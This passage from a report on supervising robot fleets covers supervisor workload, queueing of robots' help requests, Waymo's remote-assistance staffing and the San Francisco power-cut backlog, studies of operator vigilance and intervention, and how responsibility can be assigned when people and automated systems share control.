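| 17 November, noon | 118 real planned; up to 125 simulated used | One | 76 of 1,250 (6.1%) |
| 18 November, 10 am | 27 real | One | 25 of 1,094 (2.3%) |
| 18 November, 1:30 pm | 140 real and 50 simulated | Two, one of them recorded | 0 of 1,046 |

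The number of vehicles predicted overload poorly. The highest overload rate came from a shift with 26 simulated vehicles, which the team ran from a hotel conference room because of rain. On 17 November the mobile network kept failing, and the longest unbroken overload, 4 minutes 15 seconds, came while the team was restarting the system with 30 simulated vehicles. Half an hour later, the same commander had more than 100 simulated vehicles running, and the workload estimates mostly stayed in the normal range.

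Handling exceptions took the commander far more effort than giving group orders. On 16 November the team launched as many vehicles as possible in front of visitors, and many of them blocked each other. The commander would normally have let the vehicles resolve this themselves, but began issuing extra tactics to get them moving. In the first 35 minutes, 16.2% of the workload estimates were in overload, compared with 4.7% afterwards. The highest estimate came as the commander tried to work out which vehicles were still blocked and whether the returning ones had finished or been disabled.

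Both commanders said that choosing individual vehicles raised their workload, as the earlier formula for command effort predicts. One called it "not only tedious, but error prone". On one shift, this commander had to select only the simulated drones from a mixed group, knowing that a mistake could launch a real one near the safety crew.

### How far the OFFSET result goes

The biggest gap is in visual workload. The commander's headset had no eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues used a fixed average from a model of one person supervising a single large drone. Visual workload is the part most likely to grow as the display fills with vehicles, but a fixed average doesn't reflect that growth. One commander rated vision as the largest contributor to workload, and the other ranked it second.

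Other errors could have made the workload look too high. Stress raised the commanders' heart rates, which the software partly counted as physical effort. The commanders rated their own workload at 33 out of 100 on average, below the software's average of about 47. The noise meter also failed repeatedly, and software filled the gaps with random values based on the usable readings. The true share of time in overload could therefore be higher or lower than the estimate.

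The count of 100 also needs qualification. On 16 November the commander deployed 103 different vehicles over a two-hour shift, but at least 12 must have been simulated because the team had only 91 real ones. Simulated vehicles never blocked each other. In the largest deployment, on the afternoon of 18 November, the team used 110 of its 190 real and simulated vehicles, but two commanders divided the team's part of the town between them. The commander with sensors said that sharing had lowered the workload, while the other said it had raised it.

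The study also measured the commanders' workload but not how much the swarm missed. A commander who overlooks a disabled drone may have a lower workload than one who tries to rescue it. Software could easily identify the printed tags, so the commanders seldom had to judge what a camera had seen. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that less reliable recognition could increase the workload.

The test shows that a highly trained commander with a support crew can direct around a hundred robots through group orders and mostly avoid overload. A fan-out of 100 would mean that one person could keep each of those robots working, which the test doesn't show.

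### Average workload and waiting time

One person supervising robots that work separately and call for help may have plenty of time to answer all their calls over a day, but not enough when calls arrive together.

Qiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse to Advance*, provide useful figures. They trained a robot arm on difficult tasks, such as putting a test tube in place, by having it alternate between the task and its easier reverse. Each reversal reset the scene for the next attempt, and a person stepped in only when a reset failed. In the test-tube task, one robot needed 42 seconds of help during 1,365 seconds of its own work. If $N$ robots each need help for $T_{\text{int}}$ during $T_{\text{auto}}$ of work, the share of one person's time that they take up is

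$$\rho_N = N\,\frac{T_{\text{int}}}{T_{\text{auto}}} = 10 \times \frac{42}{1365} = 30.8\%$$

for ten robots. The other three tasks gave between 8.5% and 23.6%. At the 70% limit on busy time that Cummings and Mitchell cite, one person could look after 22 of the test-tube robots.

Qiao and colleagues extrapolated these figures from robots working one at a time, and they warn that an average does not limit simultaneous alerts or waiting times. Suppose that each robot needs its 42 seconds in a single call and that the calls arrive at random, independently of each other. A standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait before a person starts to help:

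$$W_q = \frac{\rho\, s}{2(1-\rho)}$$

where $s$ is the length of a call. With ten robots the average wait is about 9 seconds. With twenty, the person is busy 62% of the time and the average wait is 34 seconds, so doubling the robots more than triples the wait. The formula somewhat overstates the waits because it ignores the fact that a robot already in the queue can't call again.

Suppose that all ten robots call at the same moment and each needs 40 seconds of help. The person helps the first immediately, the second waits 40 seconds, and the last waits $9 \times 40 = 360$ seconds, or six minutes. The average wait is three minutes, about twenty times as long as with random calls. But the person has only 400 seconds of work, so over 1,365 seconds she is busy 29% of the time, slightly less than before.

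Extra staff can shorten this queue, but this is expensive. With two people, the last robot still waits 160 seconds. Bringing every wait below a minute would require five people for ten robots, and each would be busy only about 6% of the time. Combining calls about a shared problem would shorten the queue more. If one answer suits all ten robots, the whole queue takes 40 seconds.

Qiao and colleagues suggest staggering the robots' work and pausing only those that need help, though they did not test this. Staggering helps with problems that arise from the work itself, but not when a network failure, a wet floor or a faulty software update stops every robot at once.

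### Remote assistance for robotaxis

Robotaxis provide a much larger test of supervision by exception. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any given time as of 17 February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. When a car sends a question, an agent gives advice, and the car's software decides whether to follow it. The agents do not monitor cars continuously.

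The ratio of 3,000 cars to 70 agents needs adjusting before it can be compared with a fan-out. The 3,000 cars include any that are parked, charging or under repair, so each agent has fewer than 43 working cars. The 70 agents include a team that handles collisions and emergency services, so fewer than 70 may be free to answer routine questions.

The same figures also give an upper limit on how much help the cars could be getting. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. Waymo's cars gave more than 400,000 rides a week, so the agents could spend at most about 106 seconds on each ride, on average, with no idle time. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* concludes that the cars handle the vast majority of situations by themselves. The available time is too short for people to steer the cars throughout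 their journeys, but it would allow three half-minute answers on every ride.

Outsiders can't work out how busy remote workers are, or how many more vehicles they could supervise, because the companies don't disclose how often vehicles need help or how long each case takes. For *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often remote workers helped their vehicles, and all seven refused to answer.

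The job also differs between companies. Tesla told the senator's office that its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour. While driving, each operator handles only one car. According to Human Progress, which favours the technology, Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three cars but have since loosened the rule. It attributes the requirement to concern about jobs as well as safety, so the ratio was not based only on how many cars one person can manage.

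Waymo's ratio may be out of date. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports about 357,000 rides a week in California alone in September 2026, not far below the company's worldwide total in February. If Waymo has not hired more agents, each agent now covers more rides. The cars may request help less often, the agents may be busier, or both.

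### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person that it is safe to go. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but many requested confirmation at around the same time, and the resulting backlog delayed responses and added to congestion.

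This is the ten-robot queue on a larger scale. Suppose 700 cars request help at the same time and each needs 30 seconds of an agent's attention. Seventy agents might be more than enough on an ordinary Saturday, but now each has ten requests to answer. Even if they drop all other work, the last car waits four and a half minutes.

*SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, which total roughly 53 hours or more. The city's transport agency, SFMTA, described three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response.

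The count doesn't show how much of the stoppage was due to a shortage of agents. Some cars may have been stuck in traffic. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, so some cars may have been unable to reach an agent however many were on duty. A Waymo representative declined in January to give the number of stalled vehicles or a timeline, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). City officials had the stoppage data by March, but the share of stoppages due to slow answers remains unclear.

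Even so, Waymo itself gave the queue as part of the explanation. In Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, attributed the disruption to an "operational management failure" rather than to faulty software in the cars. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings, who with Mitchell had added waiting time to the fan-out formula years earlier, argued that the power cut showed a need to regulate remote assistance.

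The senator's report closely examines the time a signal takes to travel between a car and an agent, which for Waymo is typically 150 milliseconds within the United States and 250 milliseconds from abroad. A difference of a tenth of a second matters when a person is steering remotely. But a two-minute stop spent waiting for an agent is 800 times as long as the 150-millisecond delay, so the number of available agents can matter far more than the speed of the link.

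Answering calls in order of arrival may not clear a jam either. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so somebody might have to release particular cars first. An agent who sees only one car's question can't tell that answering it would free five more. The same problem arises with the three carts behind the pallet, and it would be much worse with hundreds of cars.

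Waymo responded mainly by reducing the need for calls. It had introduced the confirmation requests early on, when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked during smaller power cuts. It is now giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. During the emergency it also paused the service in the area and directed the cars to pull over and park. Because this order went to the cars as a group, the effort of giving it need not grow with their number, although some may still have needed individual help to get out of the way.

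The immediate steps Waymo listed afterwards did not include hiring more agents. This makes sense if the software can now handle dark traffic lights safely, since staffing for the worst hour of the year would leave most agents idle the rest of the time. But the software fix addresses a cause of simultaneous calls that Waymo has already encountered. An earthquake or a flood could raise questions that the software lacks the information to answer. SFMTA wants the requirements for emergency plans to grow with the size of a fleet and its service area, because more vehicles bring more risk to the whole system.

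### What a ratio must state

A ratio of robots to people means little unless it is reported with what the person does and how many robots work at the same time. It should also count everyone whose work the robots depend on, such as OFFSET's battery crew or the floor operator in HELP. Otherwise, a company could raise its ratio by giving half of the supervisor's work to someone with a different job title.

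The ratio also needs two separate limits, one for ordinary conditions and one for simultaneous calls. Let $T$ be the average time between one robot's calls, $s$ the time a person needs for each call, $D$ the longest time a robot can safely wait, and $q$ the share of the robots that may call at once. If a person should be busy no more than 70% of the time, the number of robots $n$ must satisfy both

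$$n \le 0.7\,\frac{T}{s} \qquad \text{and} \qquad q\,n \le 1 + \frac{D}{s}$$

Suppose our carts each call every 20 minutes and need 30 seconds of help, and a stopped cart can wait three minutes before it holds up urgent orders. The first limit allows one supervisor to look after 28 carts. The second allows only seven if a network fault could make every cart call at once, or 14 if no fault could affect more than half of them. The supervisor and the carts are the same in each case, so much of the disagreement about numbers may come from how severe a fault each designer plans for.

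How long a robot can wait depends heavily on what it does in the meantime. A cart can stand in an empty aisle for an hour, but a six-minute queue would use up 30% to 60% of an OFFSET drone's battery life unless the drone had a safe place to land. An uncrewed survey vessel might be able to wait for hours in open water but only minutes in a shipping lane. A ratio of robots to supervisors that is safe for one of these could be dangerous for another, even if both call for help equally often. Several robotaxi companies told the senator's office that their cars pull over or stop safely when they can't reach an agent in time. This makes a long wait safer for passengers, but a stopped car can still block a fire engine.

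The value of $s$ should include switching time, and an estimate based on recordings of ordinary calls may be too low. In the power cut, an agent who had just answered a question about one dark junction could probably answer a question about the next one faster, but an agent facing ten unrelated emergencies would have to start afresh each time.

An experiment could settle much of the dispute by having the same people supervise 10, 30 and 100 robots, with the same task and support crew each time. The participants should not have built the system. The researchers would need to record completed jobs, lost robots and the longest waits as well as workload, and to cause at least one unannounced fault that affects many robots. If participants supervising 100 robots handled the fault without losing more of them, the larger claims would be justified for that kind of work. If most of the extra robots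 stood waiting, the early limits would still apply in the conditions where supervision matters most.

Companies could provide the rest of the evidence by publishing their own records of how often robots call for help, how long people take to answer, and the waits in the worst hour of the year, along with the number of robots and people on duty at the time. San Francisco obtained some of this information for one day, but only after the cars had blocked its streets.

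## Whether people notice trouble and whether their intervention helps

A supervisor who has enough time for every robot can still miss the one that is about to go wrong. Many designs rely on the supervisor, or on someone like HELP's floor operator, to notice the problem. Critics argue that people get worse at catching the remaining errors as robots become more reliable. People also disagree about whether intervening helps, because taking over a robot may leave it worse off than letting it continue.

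### Why reliable robots are hard to watch

Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens, and it falls with time. Suppose each of our eight robots makes one serious error without calling for help in every 500 hours it works. Together the robots work 64 hours in an eight-hour shift, so the supervisor should expect such an error about once in eight shifts. If engineers make the robots ten times more reliable, she may wait about four months for one. With eighty of these more reliable robots, she should again expect an error about once in eight shifts, but she would have ten times as many robots to check.

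People also lose situation awareness when they stop making decisions. A supervisor who sends cart 4 down aisle 5 has to check that the aisle is clear. If the cart chooses the route, she can watch it go without learning anything about the aisle. With several robots, she has to keep track of the team as a whole as well as each robot, as *Cooperating Robots for Search and Rescue* points out. She might see that cart 4 has stopped without realising that it is blocking the humanoids' only way out.

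Over-reliance means accepting what a machine does without enough checking because it is usually right. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh studied this in a flight simulation in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). When people had other tasks, they missed more failures of an automatic system if its reliability stayed constant than if it varied. This difference did not appear when monitoring was their only job. A fleet supervisor nearly always has other tasks. It is also hard to say how much checking is enough, since almost every check will find nothing if serious errors come once in eight shifts.

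Someone who notices a problem needs time to understand and fix it. Nickerson and Skiena cite a study of remote driving in which the average intervention took 161 seconds. They warn against generalising from one study and say that better interfaces might shorten the time. But a cart moving at 0.8 metres per second covers almost 130 metres in that time, and the supervisor can hardly watch the other seven robots meanwhile. Nickerson and Skiena also point out that machines designed to take on more decisions when their operator is overloaded may do so exactly when human judgement is needed, because people become overloaded when a situation gets complicated.

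Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) connects several difficulties of supervising automation. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate, which leaves the operator with the hardest cases. She must also monitor the machine, but even a highly motivated person stops monitoring effectively after about half an hour if very little happens on the display. Her skills fade because she seldom uses them, yet she needs more skill than usual when she takes over, because something has probably gone wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

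Bainbridge's argument about industrial plants and similar systems also applies to robot fleets, with one difference. A fleet has problems more often than a single machine, so its supervisor may get enough practice to stay alert and skilled. But most of that practice will be on common problems, so a robotaxi agent who answers questions about blocked lanes every day may never have dealt with an earthquake.

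### How late people are

The awareness a supervisor needs also changes during a mission. CSIRO's *Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human-Robot Teams* presents a framework, based on interviews, for the gaps between the awareness a mission requires and the awareness people have. In one common gap, the operator takes a while to realise that the robot needs help.

In *HRI-SA*, Senaratne, Attfield and colleagues (2026) measured this delay with 30 people in a simulated search for disaster survivors. Each person was to explore a tunnel with one robot and a cave with two, but two people ran out of time for the second mission. They had to steer robots through tight spaces, correct wrong turns, and check photographs of possible survivors, backpacks, helmets and phones. In the cave, the screen showed only one robot's cameras, to make problems with the other robot harder to notice.

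The researchers told participants to check each photograph as soon as possible and within a minute. Every five seconds, software recorded how long the oldest unopened photograph had been waiting. In data from 28 people, the wait exceeded 30 seconds in 1,155 of 7,226 records, or 16%. Some people may have known that a photograph was waiting but been busy steering a robot, though the delay affects the robot the same way whether or not they noticed.

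Senaratne and colleagues then trained software to recognise these delays from people's eye movements, the number of photographs waiting, or both. The table shows the best model for each.

| What the software used | Delays it caught | Warnings that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs waiting | 74% | 67% |
| Eye movements | 89% | 57% |
| Both | 92% | 73% |

The eye-movement row is doubtful, because the same figures appear in the paper for a different model that used both kinds of data. The combined result is clearer, but a simple timer would recognise this delay perfectly, since the interface has the arrival time of each photograph. Eye tracking is more useful for checking whether a person has already seen an alert, or when the robot has not detected that it needs help.

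In *Estimating Situation Awareness for Human-Robot Teaming* (2025), Ali, Robert and Tilbury tried to predict whether people would recognise such problems. According to Senaratne and colleagues, participants supervised two simulated ground vehicles on a reconnaissance mission. The researchers classified each person's awareness as high or low based on requests for help at points where the vehicles needed a person. A statistical model used eye movements and how people handled a second task to predict this classification, and it was correct 74% of the time.

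That figure may be too high. The researchers split the data at random, so the model could learn a person's habits from some events and then be tested on other events from the same person. Accuracy also depends on how common each class is: if people had high awareness in 70% of cases, a program that always answered "high" would be 70% accurate. The study used data from just before each event and left out periods when the robots needed no help, which make up most of a real shift. An earlier system for people supervising five drones detected 84% of its target cases, but half of its warnings were false.

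Better awareness should improve a team's results. Senaratne and colleagues cite Wong and Seet's 2017 paper, *Workload, awareness and automation in multiple-robot supervision*, among others, to support this. But a display that shows more won't necessarily improve awareness. The project behind the 74% study set out to learn when extra information makes a team's awareness worse, according to the Automotive Research Center's *Estimating and Calibrating Situation Awareness for Improving Human-Robot Teaming Performance*.

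### Search missions with and without an operator's help

Noticing trouble matters only if people can then improve the outcome. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) tested this with real robots in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy in 16 Real-World Search*. They used a system from the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition in which robot teams searched tunnels, caves and underground urban spaces. They first reviewed four one-hour cave runs. Operators had steered robots by hand for less than nine minutes in total, and sending robots to new areas had produced two extra finds.

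Twelve half-hour missions followed at a test site in Brisbane. Two operators, each with about 100 earlier runs, searched three courses with three or four robots. Every course contained 16 objects, such as ropes, helmets and a mannequin. An operator could intervene freely on the first run of a course but had to leave the robots alone on the second. The operator checked the robots' reports during both runs.

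| Course and operator | Found when the operator could intervene | Found when the robots worked alone |
|---|---|---|
| Course 1, operator 1 | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, operator 2 | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, operator 1 | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, operator 2 | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, operator 1 | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, operator 2 | 16 | 16 |
| Total | 90 | 79 |

Robinson and colleagues give the second total as 81, apparently because they include two objects from a mission that had run out of time. They also report that the robots covered about 11% more ground with an operator's help.

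Half of the pairs were tied, and one pair accounted for seven of the eleven extra objects. In that pair, an added obstacle had narrowed a passage, and the robots working alone failed to explore most of the area beyond it. The operator thought that steering one robot past a chair, or setting a couple of waypoints, would have been enough. The operators' help therefore made little difference on most missions and a large difference on one, which the average gain of 14% doesn't show.

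Intervening also took time from other work. On average, a robot's report waited 1 minute 43 seconds for review when the operator could intervene, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when he could not. Submitting it took another 1 minute 41 seconds, compared with 31 seconds. Some of this difference may come from the order of the runs, since in the second run an operator had already searched the same course and knew where many objects were. The operators also were not told to answer quickly. But one of them said that anyone holding the joystick can't do anything else.

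Even these experts missed things. One said he couldn't have known about a motor fault until he turned to that robot and saw that it hadn't moved. Another realised only towards the end of a mission that he had overlooked a whole branch of the course. The same operator said that being in a bad mood made him want to intervene more.

The experiment can't show whether a remote operator would notice danger in time, because a safety observer walked behind each robot with an emergency stop. One operator said he left worrying about danger to the observers. The observers stopped robots for safety twice when operators could intervene and three times when operators could not, which is too few stops to compare the two conditions.

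Some interventions did harm. An operator recalled an earlier cave run in which people took over because they didn't trust the software, then rolled the robots over and damaged them. On the last course, one team of robots found all 16 objects four minutes sooner alone than with an operator's help. After watching the unaided runs, the operators said they trusted the robots more and would intervene less. They would have lost nothing by doing so on three of the six pairs, but seven objects on another.

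### What less experienced people do

Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, studied 27 people with a wider range of experience. They all watched the same recordings of one simulated robot exploring four tunnels, in which it eventually got stuck or chose a poor route. The results therefore concern people's judgement when supervising a single robot. Participants could send the robot one new waypoint in each tunnel, and the researchers then ran the simulation forward to see how much more the robot explored.

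The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the others. They reacted to obvious signs, such as a robot pausing beside a wall, whereas the five experienced people gave it time to free itself. Interventions by the experienced people and the 11 intermediates led to more exploration than leaving the robot alone. The novices' interventions made no significant difference on average, and some reduced the area explored. In one tunnel, novices and intermediates sent the robot into a narrow passage without recognising the difficulty.

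In another tunnel the robot did better alone than with anyone's help. It worked well until late in the mission, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a short new one. Only a few people recognised and corrected this mistake. Supervisors have much less to notice when a robot is moving normally in the wrong direction than when it is stuck against a wall.

Confidence was a poor guide to skill. Novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.8 for the experienced group and 4.2 for intermediates, but only 19 people answered. The study also allowed only one intervention per tunnel, so nobody could correct a bad waypoint. The statistical analysis appears to treat all 108 runs as if each came from a different person, which would make the differences look more certain than they are.

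*I call shotgun!* reports a similar result from a much larger study, in which more than 100 novices used a single real robot for a search task. Performance was better when the robot did the driving, and best when people concentrated on the search and gave the robot only occasional directions.

### When better robots make intervention worse

A simple calculation shows how the same supervisor can help one fleet and hinder another. Let $p$ be the chance that a robot is in trouble when she checks it, and $h$ the chance that she notices and fixes the problem, which saves $G$ minutes. If the robot is fine, she interferes anyway with probability $f$ and wastes $L$ minutes. Her average benefit per check is

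$$B = p\,h\,G - (1-p)\,f\,L$$

Suppose a cart is in trouble in 2% of checks, and the supervisor fixes 80% of these problems, saving 20 minutes each time. She also interferes with 5% of the healthy carts and delays each one by 4 minutes. Each check then saves an average of $B = 0.32 - 0.196 = 0.124$ minutes, or about 7 seconds. If new software halves the number of carts in trouble and her skill stays the same, $B$ becomes $0.16 - 0.198 = -0.038$ minutes, so each check loses about 2 seconds.

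She can restore the benefit by interfering less often with healthy carts. She should also focus on large losses, because the problems that remain after an update may be worse than the ones it removed. If a missed failure could injure someone, $G$ is so large that many needless stops may be worthwhile.

### Commands that come too early

Operators may also do better to wait before giving a swarm a new order, because its performance may rise for a while as its members settle after the last one. The improvement that a delayed order can bring is called neglect benevolence. Neglect time, by contrast, is based on the assumption that a robot's performance falls once a person stops attending to it.

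Suppose forty drones are spread across 40 metres, and their operator has just told them to gather. The group's width halves every 10 seconds until it reaches 10 metres. She also wants them to fly through a 10-metre gap, which takes 30 seconds, but the order to advance cancels the order to gather. Any drone too far out to fit through the gap needs another 60 seconds to go round.

| Wait before the order to advance | Width of the group | Time until the last drone is through |
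|---|---|---|
| None | 40 metres | 90 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 20 metres | 100 seconds |
| 20 seconds | 10 metres | 50 seconds |
| 40 seconds | 10 metres | 70 seconds |

Waiting 20 seconds nearly halves the time, but waiting 10 is worse than not waiting. The operator therefore has to predict when the group will be ready, and correcting it too early can waste the time she has already spent waiting.

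Walker, Nunnally and colleagues developed the idea of neglect benevolence in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency* (2012). People directed a simulated swarm in a foraging task with communication delays, and successful operators found different ways to use the time while the swarm settled. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues then tested timing directly in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (2015) by having participants choose when to redirect a swarm that was changing formation. Participants learned to come close to the best moment, and their timing improved when displays made the swarm's progress towards agreement easier to see. Both studies used simulations, so they don't show whether people could judge the moment as well with real drones in wind.

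### Which remedies have evidence

Better alerts are the most popular remedy. In Jiang and colleagues' study, most participants, especially novices, preferred the robot to ask for help, and one of Robinson and colleagues' operators wanted an alert system so that he could reach faulty robots sooner. But neither study tested whether alerts improved results. Participants in HRI-SA complained that interfaces often alerted them to tasks they were already working on, which caused fatigue and made them miss important alerts.

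Software could hold back an alert if the person has already seen the problem. Biswas, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Drivers’ Situational Awareness from Eye Gaze for Driving Assistance*, estimate from a driver's gaze which objects the driver is aware of, so that the car can avoid unnecessary warnings. Their work covers one vehicle with its driver inside. The method would need new tests for fleet supervision, because a supervisor may glance at a cart's symbol on a map without noticing that the cart has stopped.

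Adaptive displays have some direct support from studies of robot groups, since the swarm displays improved people's timing in simulation. But *Attune* (Zhou and Hong, 2026) reports that designers lack evidence on how robots' own behaviour should capture, hold or release a supervisor's attention. Its tool records where an operator looks while watching several robots, then replays the recording so that the operator can explain each shift in attention. This could show, for example, that one robot's harmless wobble keeps distracting operators from a cart that has stopped.

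Forced engagement means giving people work to keep them involved. In a simulated cockpit, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy briefly returned an automated monitoring task to people, who afterwards caught more of the automation's failures (*Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, 1996). With a fleet, compulsory steering could do the kind of damage the cave operators described. It may be safer to require an assessment, for example by asking the supervisor why cart 4 has stopped and comparing her answer with the cart's record.

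The evidence on training from robot groups is somewhat better. People learned to time their commands to a simulated swarm, and operators in the study by Robinson and colleagues recommended that newcomers watch the robots work unaided before directing them. But seeing only successful runs could teach newcomers to rely on the robots too much. A trainer could include recordings of failures, such as a robot moving smoothly towards the wrong place, and ask trainees when they would step in.

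The finding that people can't stay alert for long suggests rotating supervisors, but trials of rotation with robot teams are hard to find. Handovers also take longer as a fleet grows. If a replacement needs 15 seconds to understand what each robot is doing, taking over eight robots uses two minutes of a half-hour shift. Taking over eighty would use twenty minutes, leaving only ten before the next handover.

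## Who has the final say and who answers for the outcome

A supervisor who takes over mid-shift inherits plans that a colleague approved. If one of them goes wrong ten minutes later, it is unclear which supervisor should answer for it. Some argue that a named person must always be able to overrule any robot and must answer for the result. Others reply that nobody can do this for eighty robots, so control has to be shared among the designers who set the limits, the operators who run the site, the supervisors on duty and the automatic safeguards.

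An injured worker needs a person who can explain what happened and change it, and software can't fill that role. But the right to overrule a humanoid robot is of little use to someone who finds out it stumbled only after it has fallen.

### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an influential account of meaningful human control in 2018. It sets two conditions, neither of which requires a person to operate the system directly. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) restates both.

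A system meets the tracking condition if it would have acted differently had the relevant reasons of the relevant people been different. It meets the tracing condition if at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in a suitable position to bear moral responsibility for it.

Tracking does not specify which reasons count. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later distinguished proximal reasons, which are close to a single action, from distal ones, such as plans and values. A self-driving car may brake and merge correctly but still fail to follow its passenger's plan to get home safely rather than quickly.

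An earlier account by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, summarised by Steane and colleagues, requires people to make informed, conscious decisions, to know enough about the consequences, and to have proper training. These requirements apply more to the people who use the system, whereas a designer who stopped working on it years ago could satisfy the tracing condition.

### Two carts collide

Suppose the coordinator proposes a plan in which carts 2 and 5 cross the same junction four seconds apart. The supervisor approves it from a map that shows the routes but not the time between the carts. Cart 2 stops in the junction because its load has shifted. Shelves hide it from cart 5 until cart 5 is 0.6 metres away. Cart 5 is travelling at 0.8 metres per second. It would need 0.4 metres to stop on a dry floor, but the floor is wet and it needs 0.8 metres. The carts collide and a bin falls on a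 worker's foot.

Cart 5 tracked the proximal reason, since it braked as soon as it detected cart 2. The distal reason was the supervisor's instruction that morning to put safety before speed while the floor was wet. Engineers can test whether the coordinator tracked this reason by running the planner again without the instruction. If the plan is the same, the instruction had no effect. If the gap shrinks from four seconds to two, the coordinator responded to her reason, but not enough.

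Tracing is harder to satisfy here. The supervisor knew that the floor was wet but not that shelves blocked the sensors' view of the junction. The engineer who wrote the crossing rule knew about the shelves but assumed a dry floor. The site manager knew neither fact and had given the supervisor fifty plans an hour to approve. Each may have done their job properly, yet nobody understood enough to answer for the outcome. The supervisor approved the plan, but that doesn't show she understood it. A screen that showed the gap beside the stopping distance would have put her in a better position to answer for the outcome.

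Baum and colleagues, whose example is an AI agent that handles correspondence, also want people to set the limits in advance and revise them afterwards. They identify four ways this can fail, each with a different place to look for responsibility. The table applies them to the collision.

| Failure | What it could mean here | Who would have to explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The crossing rule had no provision for wet floors | The person who wrote the rule |
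| Translation | The software turned "leave more room" into one extra second | The coordinator's developer |
| Compliance | Cart 5 exceeded its speed limit for wet floors | The cart's manufacturer |
| Inspection | Three near misses appeared in last week's log and nobody acted | The person who reviews the log |

They also argue for "strict moral answerability", under which the person who set the rules owes others an explanation even if she was not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. One objection is that this makes responsibility depend on luck. If two managers write the same rule and only one of them has a collision, only that one has to answer for it. The objection would be stronger if answering meant punishment, but an explanation is a smaller burden, and it gives the worker more than a statement that nobody was at fault.

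### Control as joint work

In *Human control of AI systems*, Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024) argue that people and machines produce control together, and that exclusive human supervision is the wrong model. Their example is the US Army's Patriot missile system, which has fired on friendly forces and reported targets that did not exist. The Army found that training standards were missing, procedures for autonomous operation were unclear, and operators commonly lost track of what was in the air.

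An organisation can enter a vicious circle if it responds to its operators' fading skill and awareness by automating more, which erodes both further. Supervision also relies on a fixed division of tasks, which may no longer suit the situation when the environment changes. It tends to focus on the machine's performance and neglect legal and social risks.

Tsamados and colleagues think that foundation models, the large general-purpose models that many coordinators run on, make this worse. People instruct these models in conversation while the system is running, and developers keep updating them, so design and use are no longer separate stages. A supervisor who types "keep the carts off aisle 5" is doing a little of the designer's job. This is a good reason to stop treating the supervisor as the only source of control. But much of the evidence comes from older military and industrial automation,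 and it shows that supervision can fail without showing that joint control would have done better.

One objection to shared control is that it leaves nobody responsible. After the collision, the developer can say that the supervisor approved the plan, the supervisor can say that the safety software let the carts proceed, and the manufacturer can blame the wet floor. It can be just as unfair to hold people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight does this.

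Gaube and colleagues try to avoid both problems by dividing oversight into at least three layers and assigning the tasks in each to particular people. In our warehouse, the supervisor would correct single decisions in real time, engineers would look for patterns and retrain the software, and a compliance officer would enforce legal and contractual duties. Control can therefore be shared while named people remain responsible, if somebody assigns the tasks beforehand.

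This can still miss problems like the collision, where each of two people knew only part of the cause. Someone also has to answer for how the parts fit together. The site manager is the natural choice, provided she has the authority to halt the operation and enough technical help to know when she should. The assignments also have to change as the work changes. Steane and colleagues cite research that finds no strict boundary between operator, supervisor and peer in swarm teams, so a person may change roles several times in an hour.

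### When orders conflict

Two supervisors may give one cart opposite orders. In the experiment by Whetten and colleagues, each robot obeyed the last order it received, which is simple but can produce the wrong result. Suppose one supervisor sends a cart north, and two seconds later her colleague, who has newer information, sends it south. If the first order is delayed by three seconds, it arrives last and the cart goes north. Numbering each version of the plan solves this, because the cart can reject an order based on an outdated version.

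Better still, only one supervisor at a time should have the right to move each cart, and any handover should be visible. Anyone who sees danger should be able to stop a cart, but only the supervisor who has that right should be able to restart it, after checking why it stopped. If the two supervisors disagree about the restart, the cart should stay stopped until someone with authority over both decides.

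A safety filter may also block a command from someone who knows something its sensors can't detect, for example that the stopped carts are in the paramedics' way. Grosvenor and colleagues give GURU's rules engine a veto that no expected benefit can outweigh, while the human supervisor keeps an override. Anyone who copies this design has to decide whether the supervisor can override the veto.

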